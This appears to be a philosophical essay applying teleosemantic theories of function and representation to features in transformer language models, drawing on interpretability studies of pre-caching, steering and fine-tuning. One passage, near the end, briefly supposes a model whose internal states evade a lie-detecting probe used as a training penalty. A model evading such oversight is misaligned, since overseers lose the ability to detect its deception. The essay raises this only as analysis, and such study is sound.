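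The original upper layers would have worked as well as before with the frozen lower ones, so a good solution existed, but training did not find it. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that features in neighbouring layers had co-adapted in a way the upper layers could not relearn alone. In their network, each layer received input only from the one before it, so the effect may be weaker in a transformer, where every layer can read what all earlier layers wrote.

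*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied how producers and consumers form in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then another image of one of the characters. The model had to give that character's label. Because the labels changed at random between sequences, the model could not memorise them.

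To solve the task, heads in the first layer copied information about each image to the label after it. Induction heads in the second layer used this information to find the right label and copy it to the output. Before these heads formed, the model's accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent for a long time, as it chose at random between the two labels in the sequence. Its accuracy then rose to 99.99 per cent.

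Singh and colleagues explained this pattern with a toy model whose output is a product of three learned vectors, much like the two-weight case. When all three vectors are trained together, the loss plateaus and then drops suddenly, but when two are fixed at their final values, the third is learned smoothly. They looked for the same behaviour in the transformer by training it with parts of the computation supplied in perfect form, a method they call clamping. For these runs they used a single second-layer head.

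| What Singh and colleagues supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| The first-layer head's attention pattern | Much the same |
| Everything the first layer contributes | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| The first layer and the matching of queries to keys | Smoothly, with no plateau |
| The copying of the label to the output | Small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
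| The first layer and the copying | Almost smoothly |

So the induction head's progress depended on the state of its producer, as expected from the gradient for w. Part of the delay came from within the head, though, because matching and copying also had to develop together. The table doesn't show whether the producer depended on its consumer, but another test bears on this. At the end of training, Singh and colleagues removed the direct path from the first layer to the output while leaving the second layer's computation intact. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, so the first-layer heads were useful almost entirely through the heads that read them. Earlier in training, the first layer had also helped lower the loss directly.

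Training the full model produced several induction heads, and no single one was essential as a consumer. The model could reach about 98 per cent accuracy with only the strongest of them or with only the others. Each second-layer head could also learn the task when it was the only head in that layer, although more slowly. Three first-layer heads supplied the information, and their connections to the induction heads were many-to-many. If the co-adaptation condition applies here, the Normal condition for a first-layer head is that some induction head works, much as a scrubwren's call needs some listeners but no particular one.

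Training can also replace one consumer with another. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examines why a model may learn to take labels from the prompt and later rely on associations stored in its weights. The two strategies compete, but they share parts of the network, so learning one can help the model learn the other. When the example image in the prompt was identical to the query image, the bias towards the stored associations disappeared and the model kept using the prompt.

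Suppose a first-layer head developed to serve induction heads, but training later kept it because another strategy used its output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of the theory of functions that count only recent selection. On these versions, a penguin's flippers don't have the function of flight, even though its ancestors' forelimbs did. The head's output would likewise now be a message to the components that later came to use it, regardless of its original role.

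### From matched weights to functions

Millikan requires that how each part works help explain how the other performed its function, so matched weights are not enough. Two stones that grind against each other in a stream may also come to fit, though neither has the function of fitting the other.

The gradients seem to provide such an explanation. In the two-weight model, a rose from 0.5 to 1.06 because raising it reduced the error, which happened only because the consumer turned a larger state into a larger output. The producer helps explain w's rise in the same way. Weights have no offspring, but that doesn't rule out this kind of adaptation, since Millikan allows individual learning to fit producers to consumers.

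Weight decay, which researchers commonly use when training language models, makes the case stronger. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight keeps its size only if the loss keeps pushing it back up. With decay of strength λ, the two weights come to rest when

(t − y)·w·x = λa and (t − y)·a·x = λw

If x = t = 1 and λ = 0.1, both weights settle at about 0.95. The loss gradient that counteracts decay on each weight is proportional to the other weight. If we set w to 0 and freeze it, a shrinks towards zero, just as Artiga expects callers to stop calling once listeners stop responding. Without weight decay, a would keep its value, but so would a weight that never affected the loss, so persistence alone is poor evidence that a weight has a function.

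It is less clear that this process counts as selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that it does, because weight configurations that reduce the error tend to persist, as traits that increase fitness do. They think the main difference from natural selection is that mutations are random, while gradient descent moves the weights towards lower loss. They think this difference doesn't matter here, because both processes establish a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

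Another difference, which seems more serious, is that natural selection works on variants that exist, while gradient descent adjusts a single network. According to the leading theory of zebra stripes, for example, some zebras had stripes and others didn't, and the striped ones left more offspring because biting flies avoid landing on stripes. Gradient descent never builds a second network with a smaller a to see which does better, because the derivative already gives the change in loss.

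The philosopher Justin Garson defends a looser notion of selection. On his theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused the trait to be reproduced or retained more than others in a population. Neurons don't reproduce, but some outlast others because of their connections. An infant may likewise keep using a piercing cry because it attracts the father's attention better than a softer one. Garson holds that both processes create new functions.

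Critics object that hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, though no biologist would say that their hardness has a function. Requiring the rocks to affect one another doesn't answer the objection, because rocks in a tumbler affect one another too. Garson now requires members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects by using common resources. One animal at a pool may leave less water for the others, or may help them reach it. Rocks in a tumbler don't share a resource in this way.

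Attention heads in the same layer nearly meet this requirement. They are of the same type, and we could treat the remaining error as their common resource. The error, y − t, is a factor in every gradient, so once one head has reduced it, the others receive weaker corrections. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads in their model may have been racing to minimise the loss.

But no head disappears from the network. Only what each head does persists or fades, so the infant's cry is a better comparison than the survival of neurons. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the infant tries several cries. Reinforcement learning is closer to the infant's case, because the model produces several answers and training makes the ones that earned a high reward more likely.

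Brandon Conley, one of the critics Garson answers, offers a way to keep the requirement of reproduction without needing a population of components. He appeals to Millikan's derived functions. A synapse does not reproduce, but it can have a derived function if the mechanism that shaped it has the function of producing such synapses.

A similar argument might work for transformers. Engineers copy a training algorithm from project to project because it produces networks with a low loss. The algorithm would then have a proper function in Millikan's original sense, and the components it shapes could inherit functions from it. This account seems to fit gradient descent better than Garson's theory does, because it applies whether the algorithm compares rival components or calculates a derivative. It still leaves open how to divide the function of lowering the loss into functions for each component.

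### How much the condition excludes

If training does satisfy the co-adaptation condition, it may do so too easily. A hawk can exploit scrubwrens indefinitely because its success does not shape their calls. But the components of a jointly trained network share one loss, so as soon as a later component reads a direction in a way that affects the loss, gradients flow back through it to the components that write that direction. If the component that answers factual questions started out like the hawk, it would begin to reshape the direction almost immediately.

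The condition also excludes little within a single animal, because parts such as a frog's visual system and the machinery that shoots out its tongue survive or die together. Artiga's other clauses must therefore rule out most of the components that aren't consumers. For instance, a head that responds to a direction only as a side effect fails clause 1b, which requires it to have a function that the represented condition helps to explain.

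The condition does exclude some cases, particularly when researchers freeze part of a network. For example, the components that write a direction never adapt to a linear probe that reads it. Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors that adapted to the later components of a frozen model, but those components never adapted to the vectors. On the standard theory, neither the probe nor the later components count as consumers in these cases, even though both respond usefully to the state.

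A common fine-tuning method, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices called adapters, falls between joint training and training a probe. Suppose a model learned its truth direction in pretraining and later learned to answer factual questions through an adapter that reads that direction. If the adapter leaves the components that write the direction unchanged, the reader adapts to them but they don't adapt to it. If fine-tuning changes all the weights, the writers can adapt to the reader too.

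A reader is harder to classify if the existing state is already ideal for it. Its outputs are correct, so its term in the producer's gradient is zero and it has never changed the producer. But if the state became less useful to the reader, that term would correct the producer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that selection can maintain a trait by removing harmful mutations as they arise. On this reasoning, the reader could be a consumer because it helps preserve the direction, even though it didn't help create it. This is more than hypothetical because training is noisy, and each batch of text pushes the weights slightly away from their best values before later batches push them back.

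### What training selected for

The selection history also has to connect a feature to what it represents. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues that language models face serious difficulties in meeting this requirement. It concludes that a pretrained model's features represent statistics about which words appear together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their ratings of a model's answers.

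This mainly challenges claims about what features represent. The two weights adapt to each other in the same way whether the target t comes from a measurement, a sentence or someone's opinion. So if the paper is right, a model could still contain producers, consumers and representations, but a state that seemed to be about Canberra would be about words or beliefs instead.

Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, arguing that when developers fine-tune a model for factual accuracy, its internal states persist because they carry information about the world that helps it give true answers. They are more tentative about pretraining, but think it may sometimes have the same effect in domains with strict rules. For example, a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may track the positions of the pieces because they determine which moves are legal.

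The disagreement partly concerns how far back an explanation should go. A rater approves of the answer "Canberra" because she believes it is the capital of Australia, and she believes this because it is true. Fred Dretske discussed a similar problem about ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets align with the local magnetic field, which leads the bacteria down to sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. The magnets' function could be to indicate the sediment or merely the direction of magnetic north.

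Millikan would choose the sediment because the bacteria need it, and magnetic north is useful to them only as a way of reaching it. Her reasoning is less favourable to language models. During fine-tuning, the rater's approval keeps a model's weights in place, so training follows the rater's beliefs even when they are false. If the rater wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a state that leads to "Sydney" earns the reward, and one that leads to "Canberra" doesn't.

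In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) makes a related objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière, arguing that the selection history of language models gets its connection to the world from human raters. He thinks teleosemantics became credible by explaining creatures without language that evolution had selected for functions such as feeding and fleeing, and that it explains much less when success is judged by whether the language is adequate.

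The objection is strongest when feedback depends on people's opinions. When developers train a model by rewarding it for writing programs that pass automatic tests, the reward depends on what the programs do, not on what a rater believes. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point to recent models that control robots. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because they help choose actions that succeed in the physical world. In such cases, the consumers' success depends on more than text and opinion.

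The ICML paper also distinguishes representing the world from being competent about it, and argues that understanding, at least, doesn't require states that are about the world. If so, a model could answer geography questions well even if its states represented only what people believe about geography.

### Functions from deployment

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes basing a model's functions on what people use it for, instead of on how training shaped it. A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. For example, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it learned only to predict text. A component's function is then whatever it does to contribute to the system's function.

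Designers don't need to know about a component for it to have a function. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. On this proposal, the minerals had the function of forming the plates because the plates contributed to that purpose.

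The proposal allows for error, because a component can fail to make the contribution it is supposed to make. Its main argument against relying on training history is that researchers usually want to explain how a model performs the tasks people now give it, including why it fails. The roles that training stabilised may differ from the ones components play in those tasks.

This proposal would remove the co-adaptation condition for the consumer of a direction. In a chatbot deployed to answer factual questions, the component that reads the truth direction to answer them would have a function even if the direction had never adapted to it. Researchers could identify such functions from the finished model and its use, without studying its training. Even a network that a random number generator produced by accident would acquire functions once someone deployed it.

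The drawback is that functions change with use. If one company uses a model to answer factual questions and another uses the same weights to imitate the views of fictional characters, the same state could be false in the first product and correct in the second. A trained model that nobody had yet used or intended for any purpose would have no such functions.

The proposal also relies on human intentions, which are themselves about things. Garson argues that a theory of mental representation that relies on such functions is circular, because it uses representation to explain representation. That objection rules out using deployment functions to explain all representation, but it is less damaging to a theory that applies them only to AI systems and explains human thought in some other way.

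### Whether cooperation is needed

Another response keeps functions based on history but drops the requirement that producers and consumers cooperate. Stegmann (2009), in *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals*, argues that consumers alone make something a representation and determine its content. As Artiga explains the view, smoke or tree rings could represent something to an organism that evolved to use them, even though nothing produces them to inform it.

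The two-weight model gives a simple case on which the theories disagree. If we freeze the producer at a = 0.5 and train only the consumer, the consumer's weight rises to 2 and the output is correct, but the producer never adapts to the consumer. On Stegmann's view, the state can represent the input, provided that training gave the consumer a suitable function. On Artiga's, it can't, because the consumer's success didn't shape the producer. In reservoir computing, engineers likewise leave a large random network unchanged and train only an output layer to read it.

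The theories also disagree about content when the producer has adapted to one consumer and another exploits the signal. Male wolf spiders court females by waving and tapping their forelegs. Jumping spiders that eat wolf spiders use the display to find them. If only a jumping spider is watching, Stegmann's account implies that the display represents food. Artiga holds that it still means a male is willing to mate, because the display evolved with females as its audience.

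On Stegmann's view, the component that answers factual questions is therefore a full consumer even if it reads the truth direction through an adapter. The direction would mean "this is true" for that component, and the model's answer about Australia would be based on a false state. On Artiga's view, the state would keep the content it acquired from the components it developed with, and the later component would be using it for a purpose it doesn't suit.

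Artiga has two ways of handling predatory fireflies, whose flashes seem to be signals even though the predator doesn't cooperate with its prey. One is to deny that the flashes are signals. The larvae of a certain beetle gather into a clump that looks and smells like a female bee, and male bees try to mate with it. Nobody infers from this that the clump is a bee, and a male firefly could likewise be wrong to treat the predator's flash as a signal. The other is to say that the flash has the same content as the signal of the females it imitates, because it is a copy of that signal. If those females began to flash more brightly, predators would probably evolve to do the same.

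These options differ on what a vector represents when researchers add it to the residual stream. If an imitation isn't a signal, the added vector represents nothing, though later components respond to it as they would to the model's own state. If a copy inherits the content of the original, whether the vector represents anything depends on how it was produced. Cheng and colleagues calculated a refusal vector from the model's own activations, so it would change if the model came to encode refusal along a different direction. That vector could therefore inherit the content of the state it copies. Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find vectors that improved the model's answers, without copying any existing state, so there is no comparable reason to think their vectors have content.

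## Which readers shaped a feature during training

In Millikan's theory, a direction's consumers depend on its history, so the components that read it in a finished model may not be its consumers. A head may read a direction that formed before the head affected the loss, and a component that once helped to shape a direction may no longer read it. To find consumers in her sense, researchers need to know which readers passed the training gradient back to the components that write the direction.

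The most revealing features are those that don't help predict the next token. For example, a model trained on a board game may represent a piece that doesn't currently affect which moves are legal. The loss at that point depends only on the next move, so something else must explain why the model represents the piece.

### Writing for later positions

A state at one position affects the prediction there and, through attention, the predictions at later positions. Training minimises the sum of all these losses. If θ_i stands for the weights as they act at position i, and ℓ_j for the loss at position j, the gradient is

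∇ℓ = Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at the position where the weights act. The terms with j > i train the weights to write information at one position that helps with later predictions. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) named this pre-caching, which means computing information because later positions will use it, even if it doesn't help the current prediction. They contrasted it with breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the current prediction that also turn out to help later ones. A head at a later position can therefore use a breadcrumb without having shaped it during training.

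Wu and colleagues measured pre-caching by training models with the gradient blocked wherever a head reads from an earlier position. They call this myopic training. The head's weights still learn to read the earlier state, but the components that wrote that state receive no gradient from the head. Every reader at a later position is then an eavesdropper by Artiga's definition.

The first experiment used a task that rewards pre-caching. Each position n holds a random number x_n. The model usually has to output x_n, but with probability p it must output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers. The easiest solution is to compute sin(10x_n) at position n, where it never helps, and let later positions collect it. With p = 0.3, ordinary two-layer models reached a loss of 0.003 and myopic ones 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Even with p = 0.01, when later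 positions never need about 90 per cent of the sines, the ordinary loss was 0.096 and the myopic loss 1.10. The computation at a position can therefore adapt to later readers even if they use its result only occasionally.

On ordinary language, by contrast, a model with GPT-2 small's architecture reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the normal model gave the correct token only about 13 per cent more probability on geometric average. A model that could not use earlier positions at all reached 5.33. Breadcrumbs alone therefore provided most of the benefit of reading earlier positions.

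A small gap shows that a model can do well without pre-caching, but the normal model may still pre-cache. Wu and colleagues therefore trained another model to make only current predictions while it read earlier states from the frozen normal model. Its loss was 3.26, so the normal model gave up very little current accuracy to help later positions. They also fine-tuned existing Pythia checkpoints of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size.

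The task matters too. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's processing of a prompt reveals about the tokens it will later produce. On text generated from a formal grammar, this information declined steadily for tokens further ahead, but it remained high on a task that required looking ahead.

Losses at later positions in past training texts explain why a model now writes something useful for later positions (pre-caching). This requires no foresight from training, just as a squirrel's instinct to store nuts required none from evolution. The instinct evolved because earlier squirrels that stored nuts survived the winter. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) point out in *Sex and Death* that natural selection cannot favor a trait that is harmful now because it will be useful later.

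### Splitting the gradient for one state

Comparing whole models through myopic training doesn't show why a particular feature developed. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) extends the analysis to individual features. It also adds a route by which training can shape a feature that Wu and colleagues had not studied, which exists because a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

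Take the residual-stream state r at position i after layer k. Let L_j be the loss on the prediction made at position j, and let L_j^sg be the same loss with the gradient blocked at r, so that backpropagation treats r as a constant. The difference between their gradients is the part that passes through r. The whole gradient then splits into

direct = ∇L_i − ∇L_i^sg

pre-cached = Σ_{j>i} (∇L_j − ∇L_j^sg)

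shared = Σ_j ∇L_j^sg

The direct part comes from the next-token prediction at the state's own position, and the pre-cached part comes from predictions at later positions that depend on r. The shared part comes from effects on the loss that don't pass through r. For example, a weight change that improves a prediction elsewhere in the text also changes what the model writes at position i. Adding the three lines cancels the blocked terms and leaves the full gradient ∇L.

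The shared part also includes cases where a later head reads position i before layer k. If researchers set k far above the layer that wrote the feature, a reader that responded immediately will count as shared.

These gradients describe changes to weights. To connect them to a feature, Rofin and colleagues take a direction w from a linear probe on the finished model and define the feature's mismatch as

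R(θ) = ½(w·r_θ − w·r_θ*)²

where θ is the current set of weights and θ* the final set. The influence of a gradient G is the rate at which the mismatch changes when the weights move along G:

I(G) = dR(θ + εG)/dε at ε = 0

The influence equals the dot product of ∇R and G. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive influence means the step brings the feature closer to its final value.

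Suppose the state at every position is ax, where a is a single weight. At the position of interest x is 1, and a is 0.4 now and 1 at the end of training. The mismatch is 0.18 and its derivative is −0.6. If the direct, pre-cached and shared gradients are 0, −0.3 and −0.5, their influences are 0, 0.18 and 0.30. A step of size 0.1 should reduce the mismatch by about 0.048, and the actual reduction is 0.045. Most of the reduction comes from sharing, and none from the prediction at this position.

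Rofin and colleagues sum the influences over all of training. They train the model twice, because they need the final weights and the probe to measure progress towards them. The second run repeats the first exactly, with the same starting weights and data order. With the Adam optimiser, they keep a separate running average for each of the three parts of the gradient and scale them all by the same factors, so that the parts still add up to the actual step.

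The method shows where in the text the relevant loss arose, but it doesn't identify the reader. Pre-cached influence must have passed through an attention head at a later position, but any of hundreds of heads could be responsible. Blocking the gradient at a single head's input would isolate that head's contribution, but each head tested would require extra computation.

A more basic limitation is that influence captures only how much a feature changes. Once a feature is close to its final value, ∇R is close to zero, and so is the influence of every gradient. A reader that only keeps a finished feature from drifting therefore gets a score near zero, even though on Millikan's theory maintaining a trait can give it a function just as creating it can.

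### Which gradients built the features

Rofin and colleagues first tested the method on two toy tasks. In the majority task, ten random tokens precede ten more drawn from whichever tokens were most frequent among the first ten. The feature is which token is most frequent so far, and it doesn't help predict the random tokens. In the conditioned version, the second half depends on which token most often followed "A", and the feature is whether the preceding token is "A".

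One experiment compared models trained normally with models trained myopically. Some of each kind had separate weights before and after the tenth token, which stopped the two halves from sharing circuits. Probes recovered the features from the random part least well in myopic models with separate weights, and removing either restriction improved recovery. In normal models on the majority task, the shared gradient contributed most to the features during the random part. This changed at the tenth token, where the model first needs the answer for its next prediction.

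On the conditioned task, normal training gave an accuracy of at least 0.99, while myopic models reached only 0.76, which shows the limits of sharing. Before the tenth token, knowing whether the preceding token is "A" doesn't help with the immediate prediction. At those positions, the information is useful only to heads that read it from later positions, so those heads are strong candidates for its consumers. The circuit that solves the task needs one layer to record this information and the next to read it, and Rofin and colleagues conclude that the circuit cannot develop without pre-caching.

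The board-game experiment used OthelloGPT, a model trained to predict legal moves in Othello, where players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. A square counts as useful at a given moment if flipping its disc would change the set of legal next moves. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the summed influence on the model's representation of the squares.

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Squares irrelevant to the next move |
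|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For irrelevant squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, but the other two influences are positive. The model therefore represents these squares, though less well than useful ones. This helps explain why other researchers found OthelloGPT's representation of the board fragile, especially when different boards allow the same moves. The experiment covered one training run and the 16 central squares, and the results varied considerably during a game.

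A small model trained on children's stories had a loss of 3.29 when Rofin and colleagues blocked gradients to other positions and 2.53 when they didn't. The model trained without blocking gave the correct token about twice as much probability on average. This gap is much larger than the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, which is surprising because they also found that the gap grows with model size. The story model had only four layers and trained for 1,000 steps, so the comparison is weak evidence about language models in general.

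The models hardly needed pre-caching for grammar. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both kinds of model, and direct influence on these features was larger than pre-cached influence. The exception was a feature for a token's position in the original story. In the middle layers, pre-cached influence on this feature exceeded direct influence, and it began partway through training. Heads that read a word's part of speech from a later position may therefore be using breadcrumbs. Heads that read the story position probably helped to shape that feature.

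### A ratio for finished models

Repeating the training of a large model would be very expensive, so Rofin and colleagues estimated the balance of influences from interventions. They remove a feature at position i and compare the model's predictions with and without it. If d_j is the divergence between the two predictions of token j, the ratio is

Q(w) = (Σ_{j>i+1} d_j) / d_{i+1}

If removing a feature changes the next-token prediction by 0.02 and later predictions by a total of 0.10, Q is 5. Under certain approximations, Q equals the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence near the end of training.

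They computed Q for 14,565 features from layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. Features related to code or text structure were more common at very high and very low values of Q. A feature for class and method definitions had a Q of about 13,700, while one for references to scripts and stylesheets in web pages had a Q of 0.002. Adding high-Q features to the residual stream made the model write more code and punctuation.

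Q can't show which readers shaped a feature. It applies only near the final weights, leaves out the shared part, and assumes that the model fits its data perfectly and that the intervention is small. Rofin and colleagues also looked only ten tokens ahead, so they could miss readers further on, and a huge ratio may be partly due to a next-token effect close to zero. Most importantly, Q depends on what reads the feature now. If training built a feature to predict the next token and heads at later positions then began to use it, Q could be just as high as if training had built it for those heads.

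They also tested whether pre-caching, an explanation Wu and colleagues had considered, is why researchers can read future tokens from a model's current state. They trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead and found that it relied less on features with high Q. This favours breadcrumbs as the main explanation, and it means that a state can predict later tokens even if training did not prepare it to.

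### By-products and types

If the shared gradient alone built a feature at some position, no reader of the state at that position helped form it. The closest biological comparison is a by-product trait, such as male nipples. The usual explanation is that men have nipples because men and women develop by much the same process and nipples are useful in women, not because of anything nipples do for men.

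Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, distinguishes traits that selection merely preserved from traits that it preserved for a particular effect. A trait has a proper function only if a lineage survived because the trait correlated with that effect. She says useful by-products have functions only in Cummins's sense, as contributions to some capacity of the system. On this reasoning, the majority feature at the fifth random token is a by-product that has no consumer and represents nothing, even though a probe can recover it.

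One reply is that functions belong to types, not to positions. A deaf ear still has the function of hearing because of what other ears did. The same weights act at the fifth token and the fifteenth, so the states they produce belong to one type. Each state also doesn't need its own selection history. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that derived functions already cover traits that first appear within an individual's lifetime.

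The reply works well for OthelloGPT. The direction for a given square is the same whether or not any legal move currently depends on that square, and training kept the direction partly because legal moves often do. A state that represents the square as black can therefore be false even when no legal move depends on it, just as a beaver's splash means danger even if no other beaver hears it.

The argument proves too much if nothing limits the types, because men's nipples would then have the function of feeding infants and would constantly fail at it. Millikan's definition of derived functions suggests a limit, because it requires the device to normally perform its function by making such products in such circumstances. "Normally" refers to how the device succeeded in the past, so success can be rare. In Othello, a square that is irrelevant now may matter a few moves later, and attention heads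 can retrieve information about it from the earlier state.

In the random part of the majority task, by contrast, a head can find the most frequent token by attending equally to all the original tokens, so no later component needs the running answer. If none ever used it, the states there are better described as having no function than as failing to perform one. A shared feature can thus inherit a function from other positions, but only where states of that kind have sometimes helped a reader. That reader may be at a different position, or may have been active only in other texts.

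### Readers and states without a shared history

A probe trained on a finished model had no influence on how the producer learned to write the feature. Rofin and colleagues use such probes to choose w, so their method traces the history of whatever the probe detects. Before attributing that history to a consumer, researchers would need to check that the model's own components read the same direction.

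If developers continue training with the probe's output in the loss, gradients pass through the probe to the components that write the direction, and these writers adapt to the probe. Even then, the probe may not become a consumer. Suppose training penalises the model whenever a probe detects a lie, and the probe also learns from the model's new states. The writers could reduce the penalty by evading detection. The probe and the writers would then shape each other as predators and prey do, but they would not depend on each other's success, and Artiga's clause requires that they do.

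An added steering vector is the opposite case, because trained readers receive a state that did not arise in training. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under assumptions that fit ordinary training, prompts can produce almost none of the states that steering creates. Only finitely many prompts fit within a model's context limit, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. The set of weights for which a steered state lands exactly on one of these points has probability zero. Even if someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the states almost surely diverge at the next.

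The theorem concerns exact matches, so it applies even to a vector far too small to change the output. It therefore doesn't show that steered states are unusual inputs for the components that read them. On Millikan's theory, a state's origin matters more than whether a prompt could have produced it. If adding a vector happened to produce an exact copy of a natural state, that copy would have the right structure but no function, like her accidental double. There is a better case that activation patching preserves function, because it copies a state that trained components produced on another text.

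Large interventions raise a separate problem because they may activate dormant pathways, like the one in Makelov and colleagues' tiny network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these hidden pathways. Such a pathway responds to the added vector, but that response can't have helped shape a natural feature.

### New consumers after fine-tuning

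Fine-tuning could give an existing feature a new consumer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports suggestive evidence from chat models and the base models they came from. The base models' states aligned strongly with the chat models' refusal direction on harmful requests and weakly on harmless ones. Base models don't follow instructions by default, so fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing signal of harm to refusal.

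Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning with a word such as "Wait". They ran base Llama 3.1 8B on texts written by a reasoning model fine-tuned from it. They averaged the base model's layer 10 states from about 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking and subtracted the overall average. Adding the resulting vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack more. Neither this vector nor a similar one from the reasoning model's states had that effect on the base model. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

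The base model's vector barely raised the scores of "wait" and "but" directly, so later components must have converted it into backtracking. Fine-tuning apparently changed how those components respond to it. But the direction was active on many tokens where no backtracking followed, and sometimes inactive where it did. Steering with the vector induced backtracking at moderate strengths but not small ones, and random noise also produced some extra backtracking. Ward and colleagues conclude that they found only one part of the mechanism, in a single reasoning model.

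A component that appears to be a new consumer of a feature may also respond only when the feature is unnaturally strong. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features in Gemma 2 that distinguish people, films, songs and cities the model knows from those it doesn't. The feature for unknown entities already has plausible readers in the factual-recall circuit, because strengthening it reduces the attention of heads that retrieve facts about the entity. In the chat model, strengthening it also made the model decline to answer almost every question about unknown entities. They concluded that fine-tuning had repurposed the feature.

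Che and Li (2026) retested the claim in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering at the published strength raised the share of declined answers from 33 to 79 per cent. But setting the feature at the entity's last token to a value near the top of its natural range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Pushing it beyond that range at the same token added 12 points. To check that their method could detect effects at natural values, they set a refusal direction to its natural average for refused requests, and refusals rose by 29 points.

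These results make it doubtful that the feature has a new consumer, but they don't rule it out. Ferrando and colleagues also greatly reduced refusals by stopping every component from writing the direction, whereas Che and Li changed one token at one layer. When Che and Li removed the refusal direction at one place, refusals fell by 6 points, and when they removed it everywhere, refusals fell by 45. The chat model may also read the same information in a different form. When Che and Li instead used the average difference between known and unknown entities, copying its natural values in Llama reproduced 89 per cent of the usual difference in declined answers, although removing it eliminated only 7 per cent.

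A feature didn't originally develop for a new reader, even if that reader responds to it at natural strength. Biologists call a trait an exaptation when it evolved for one purpose but now serves another. Sterelny and Griffiths give the example of feathers, which probably evolved to keep animals warm and later served in flight. Selection can then rework the trait for its new use. Fine-tuning can likewise rework a feature for a new reader if it updates the components that write the feature's direction.

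A feature can gain a new consumer during fine-tuning without changing what it represents. For example, the heads that retrieve facts and the components that decline to answer could both use a feature representing that the model knows little about the entity. If so, fine-tuning added a new response to the feature but left its meaning unchanged. The backtracking direction is harder to assess because nobody knows what it represented in the base model.

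Researchers could test whether a new reader meets the co-adaptation condition by fine-tuning a model twice from the same checkpoint, once normally and once with the gradient blocked where the new reader reads the direction. The reader would still learn in both runs, but in the second the gradient through it could not change the writers. If the direction faded or became less accurate only in the second run, the new reader was helping to maintain it and could be a consumer, even though the direction first developed for something else.
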